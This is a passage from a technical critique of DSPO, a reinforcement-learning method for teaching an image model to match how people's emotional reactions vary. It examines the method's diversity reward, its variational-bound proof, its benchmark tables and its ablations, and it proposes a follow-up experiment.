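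Longer lists still give an incentive to spread out, but a weaker one. If the average of $K$ candidates is on target, each candidate contributes its distance from the target divided by $K-1$. For example, the balloon's target valence is 7, with a spread of 1.25. Ignoring the other two dimensions, a list with valences of 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8 averages 7 and earns 0.11. A list with four of the most pleasant words in the language, at 8.4, and one of the most unpleasant, at 1.4, has the same average but earns 0.33.

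The target's spread does not correct this, because it only sets the unit of distance. Two candidates one rating point either side of the mean are at $d = 2$ and earn 0.86 if the target's standard deviation is 0.5, but are at $d = 0.5$ and earn 0.39 if it is 2. So a balanced list of contrasting emotions gets a higher reward when the target is narrow, even though calibrated diversity would require less variety there.

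### What else limits the extremes

The other rewards and the model's pretraining make such lists less likely than the formula alone implies. Moving a pair from $d = 1$ to $d = 3$ adds only about 0.1 to the total reward, while a correct final pick adds 1. The model also conditions its final pick on the text before it, so an absurd list would probably make a correct pick less likely. The model is prompted to justify each candidate, and after pretraining it is unlikely to propose "grief" for a birthday party. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 slightly discourages it from learning to do so.

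None of this scores the list's spread directly. If every rollout in a group picks the right category, the accuracy rewards cancel, and differences between the lists can determine the advantages. Standard GRPO would then enlarge even a small difference by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The image-masking weights are of limited help. Two candidates at equal distances on opposite sides make equal contributions, so the weights have no effect. The weights can reduce the reward for the lopsided list of five, whose unpleasant word makes the largest contribution, but that word still counts fully in the average, where it balances the other four. Even if its weight were zero, the list would earn 0.24, more than twice as much as the moderate list. The weights also depend on the model's own probabilities, which can show that a region influences the model's answer but not that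 people would feel that emotion.

### The variational-bound argument

Ye and colleagues also present a proof that DSPO is a "variational lower bound of genuine human emotion". They aim to maximise the conditional mutual information $I(O; Z \mid V)$, where $V$ is the picture, $O$ is the model's response and $Z$ is the human emotion. This measures how much the response reduces uncertainty about the emotion for someone who already has the picture.

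The model writes its response from the picture and a fixed prompt, without access to any particular viewer's reaction. Given the picture, the response and the reaction are independent, so their mutual information is zero for every policy. If 30% of viewers feel awe at the balloon, the next viewer's chance of feeling awe is still 30% after the model answers "awe". A lower bound on this mutual information therefore gives no reason to prefer a good policy to a bad one.

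The term $\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P^*}[\log Q(Z \mid O)]$ in the proof would make a better reward than the formula DSPO uses. It is the average log probability that a distribution $Q$, derived from the response, assigns to emotions drawn from the target $P^*$. This logarithmic score is highest when $Q$ matches the target. The proof links the term to DSPO's objective but does not derive the diversity reward from it.

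To see the difference, let $Q$ be a bell curve with the candidates' own mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. In one dimension, leaving out a constant, the score is

$$-\log s - \frac{\sigma^{*2} + (m - \mu^*)^2}{2s^2}$$

For the pairs in the table, the score is −1.31 at ±0.5, −0.50 at ±1 and −1.15 at ±3. It is highest at ±1, where the candidates' spread matches the target's. The score is also higher for "0 and +1" (−1.81) than for "+2 and +3" (−13.8), the reverse of DSPO's order. A reward based on this score would limit the spread as well as the average, although outside Emotion6 its target would still come from one label and a caption.

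### Accuracy on new datasets

Ye and colleagues mainly compare their method with *EMO-R3* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method that uses hard labels throughout. In EMO-R3, the model rereads its own reasoning and earns extra reward if it judges that the reasoning fits the picture, and if the emotion it infers from the reasoning matches the label.

The table gives accuracy against hard labels after training Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts pictures, on EmoSet with eight rollouts per prompt.

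| Method | EmoSet | Emotion6 | WebEmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 77.2% | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| GRPO | 75.5% | 57.9% | 49.4% |
| EMO-R3 | 76.4% | 59.3% | 49.7% |
| DSPO | 76.7% | 66.9% | 54.0% |

DSPO barely changed accuracy on the training dataset but clearly raised it on the two new ones. Training on Emotion6 instead produced the same pattern. Across both setups, accuracy on new datasets averaged 59.4% for DSPO and 53.6% for EMO-R3. The abstract's "+10.8%" is this difference of 5.8 percentage points written as a relative gain.

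Partial credit for near misses may explain much of the improvement. Emotion6 includes joy and surprise, while EmoSet divides positive feelings into amusement, awe, contentment and excitement. A model that has learned that these feelings are close to joy should adapt more easily to EmoSet's categories. The coordinates would be useful in this way even if the model had not learned how much people disagree.

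The baselines also need caution. The supervised, GRPO and EMO-R3 scores are identical to those Fang and colleagues had published, so Ye and colleagues seem to have copied them. Fang and colleagues trained and tested on random subsets of 2,000 pictures, so the comparison is fair only if DSPO used the same subsets. In another row of the table, Ye and colleagues list scores for a model called LLaVA under supervised training, but Fang and colleagues report those scores for a method with no training.

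### Distance from people's answers

In the most relevant test, each model trained on EmoSet and then labelled every Emotion6 picture 50 times. Ye and colleagues compared how often the model gave each emotion as its final answer with how often the annotators chose that emotion. This measures the model's sampled distribution, which DSPO does not reward directly.

In the table, the people's distribution is the first argument of the KL divergence. Entropy runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all six categories are equally common. Entropy error is the absolute difference between the model's entropy and people's. All four measures are averages over the pictures.

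| Method | Model entropy | Entropy error | KL divergence | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.395 | 0.397 | 1.940 | 0.457 |
| EMO-R3 | 0.623 | 0.274 | 0.650 | 0.244 |
| GRPO | 0.581 | 0.298 | 0.702 | 0.260 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 0.763 | 0.329 | 0.884 | 0.295 |
| DSPO | 0.696 | 0.209 | 0.372 | 0.169 |

The entropy bonus produced dispersion without calibration. It made answers more varied than any other method did, but moved them further from people's answers than ordinary GRPO did. DSPO's answers were less varied than the entropy-bonus model's and much closer to people's on every measure.

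The exact KL figures depend on a small constant that the program adds to each count to handle answers that never occur in the 50 samples. The paper does not give its value. If people choose an emotion 10% of the time and the model never does, that emotion adds 0.17 to the KL divergence with a constant of 1, and 0.62 with a constant of 0.01. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is less sensitive to the constant. It fell by 35% between GRPO and DSPO, compared with 47% for KL, so the improvement does not depend on the choice of measure.

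The cause of the improvement is less clear. DSPO also recognised the emotions in Emotion6 more accurately, and a model that identifies the most common emotion more often will usually be closer to people's answers even if it has learned nothing about disagreement. EMO-R3 was also slightly closer to people's answers than GRPO, though it has no distributional target. The entropy error is a more specific test, but a model can also reduce it by matching people's average level of variety more closely. The reported errors imply that people's average entropy was between 0.49 and 0.79, and DSPO's, at 0.696, is within that range. The paper does not show whether DSPO's answers varied more on the pictures that people disagreed about more.

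The comparison also lacks a model that used DSPO's prompt without its diversity reward. Listing five emotions before choosing one could by itself make the final picks more varied.

### Which parts of the reward matter?

Ye and colleagues tested parts of the reward separately but measured only accuracy. The table gives average accuracy across EmoSet, Emotion6 and WebEmo after training on EmoSet. The first row is for the version with image masking but no diversity reward.

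| Diversity reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.29% |
| Distances between all pairs of candidates | 60.34% |
| Distance of the average from the target | 61.69% |
| Leave-one-out contributions | 64.39% |
| Average and leave-one-out together | 65.84% |

Rewarding pairwise distance between the candidates, without a target, lowered accuracy, so the target seems to matter. Most of the gain came with the leave-one-out contributions, which depend on the target but also reward balanced extremes. If these extremes had dominated training, accuracy would probably have fallen, as it did with pairwise distance. The model's knowledge and the accuracy reward may have been enough to keep them from dominating at the chosen settings.

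Accuracy depended on those settings, averaging 60.57% with one candidate, 63.28% with three, 65.84% with five and 62.08% with seven. Ye and colleagues suggest that longer lists contain redundant emotions and add noise. They do not explain how they handled the one-candidate case, where the formula is undefined because removing the only candidate leaves nothing to average. A fixed list of five also suits the balloon better than a picture that everyone agrees on.

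Raising the weight of the diversity reward from 0.01 to 0.3 mainly improved accuracy on new datasets, but raising it to 0.5 reduced accuracy on both old and new datasets. The stronger reward may have begun to favour contrasting lists over sensible ones, or it may have shifted training away from the final pick. The paper gives no measurements of the lists' spread that could distinguish these explanations.

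The results depend surprisingly heavily on how the features are masked. The average was 64.15% without masking. Setting the features in the cited box to zero raised it to 65.84%, but replacing them with their mean lowered it to 60.80%. Ye and colleagues explain that the mean leaves some of the region's meaning in place. The five-point difference between the two kinds of masking is large for such a small part of the method, and the paper does not report repeated runs that would show how much of it is due to chance.

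### An experiment to separate the explanations

A first step would be to report the existing results separately for pictures with low, medium and high disagreement. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *AmbER²*, a study of emotion in speech that used supervised training on annotators' votes. On podcast recordings, their method lowered the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.368 to 0.328, with the clearest gains at low and moderate disagreement. They also found that divergence tends to fall as people disagree more, even for the baseline, because two spread-out distributions are naturally closer together. Comparisons between rewards should therefore hold the level of disagreement fixed.

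A stronger experiment would use pairs of Emotion6 pictures whose annotators' answers have nearly the same average coordinates but different spreads. For example, one picture might surprise almost everyone, while the other divides people between joy and fear. The averages aren't enough to distinguish the two pictures, so a model that varies its answers more on the divisive one must have learned something about the spread.

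Researchers could train three copies of the same model on other Emotion6 pictures, all with DSPO's four-step prompt. The first copy would get no diversity reward, the second DSPO's, and the third the logarithmic score, with the spread of the annotators' answers as part of its target. Each copy would then label the paired pictures many times. If the model learns only the average from DSPO's reward, the second copy should distinguish the divided pictures no better than the first, and the third should distinguish them more clearly. If the second copy matches the third, the model must learn about disagreement from DSPO training in some way that the formula alone does not explain.
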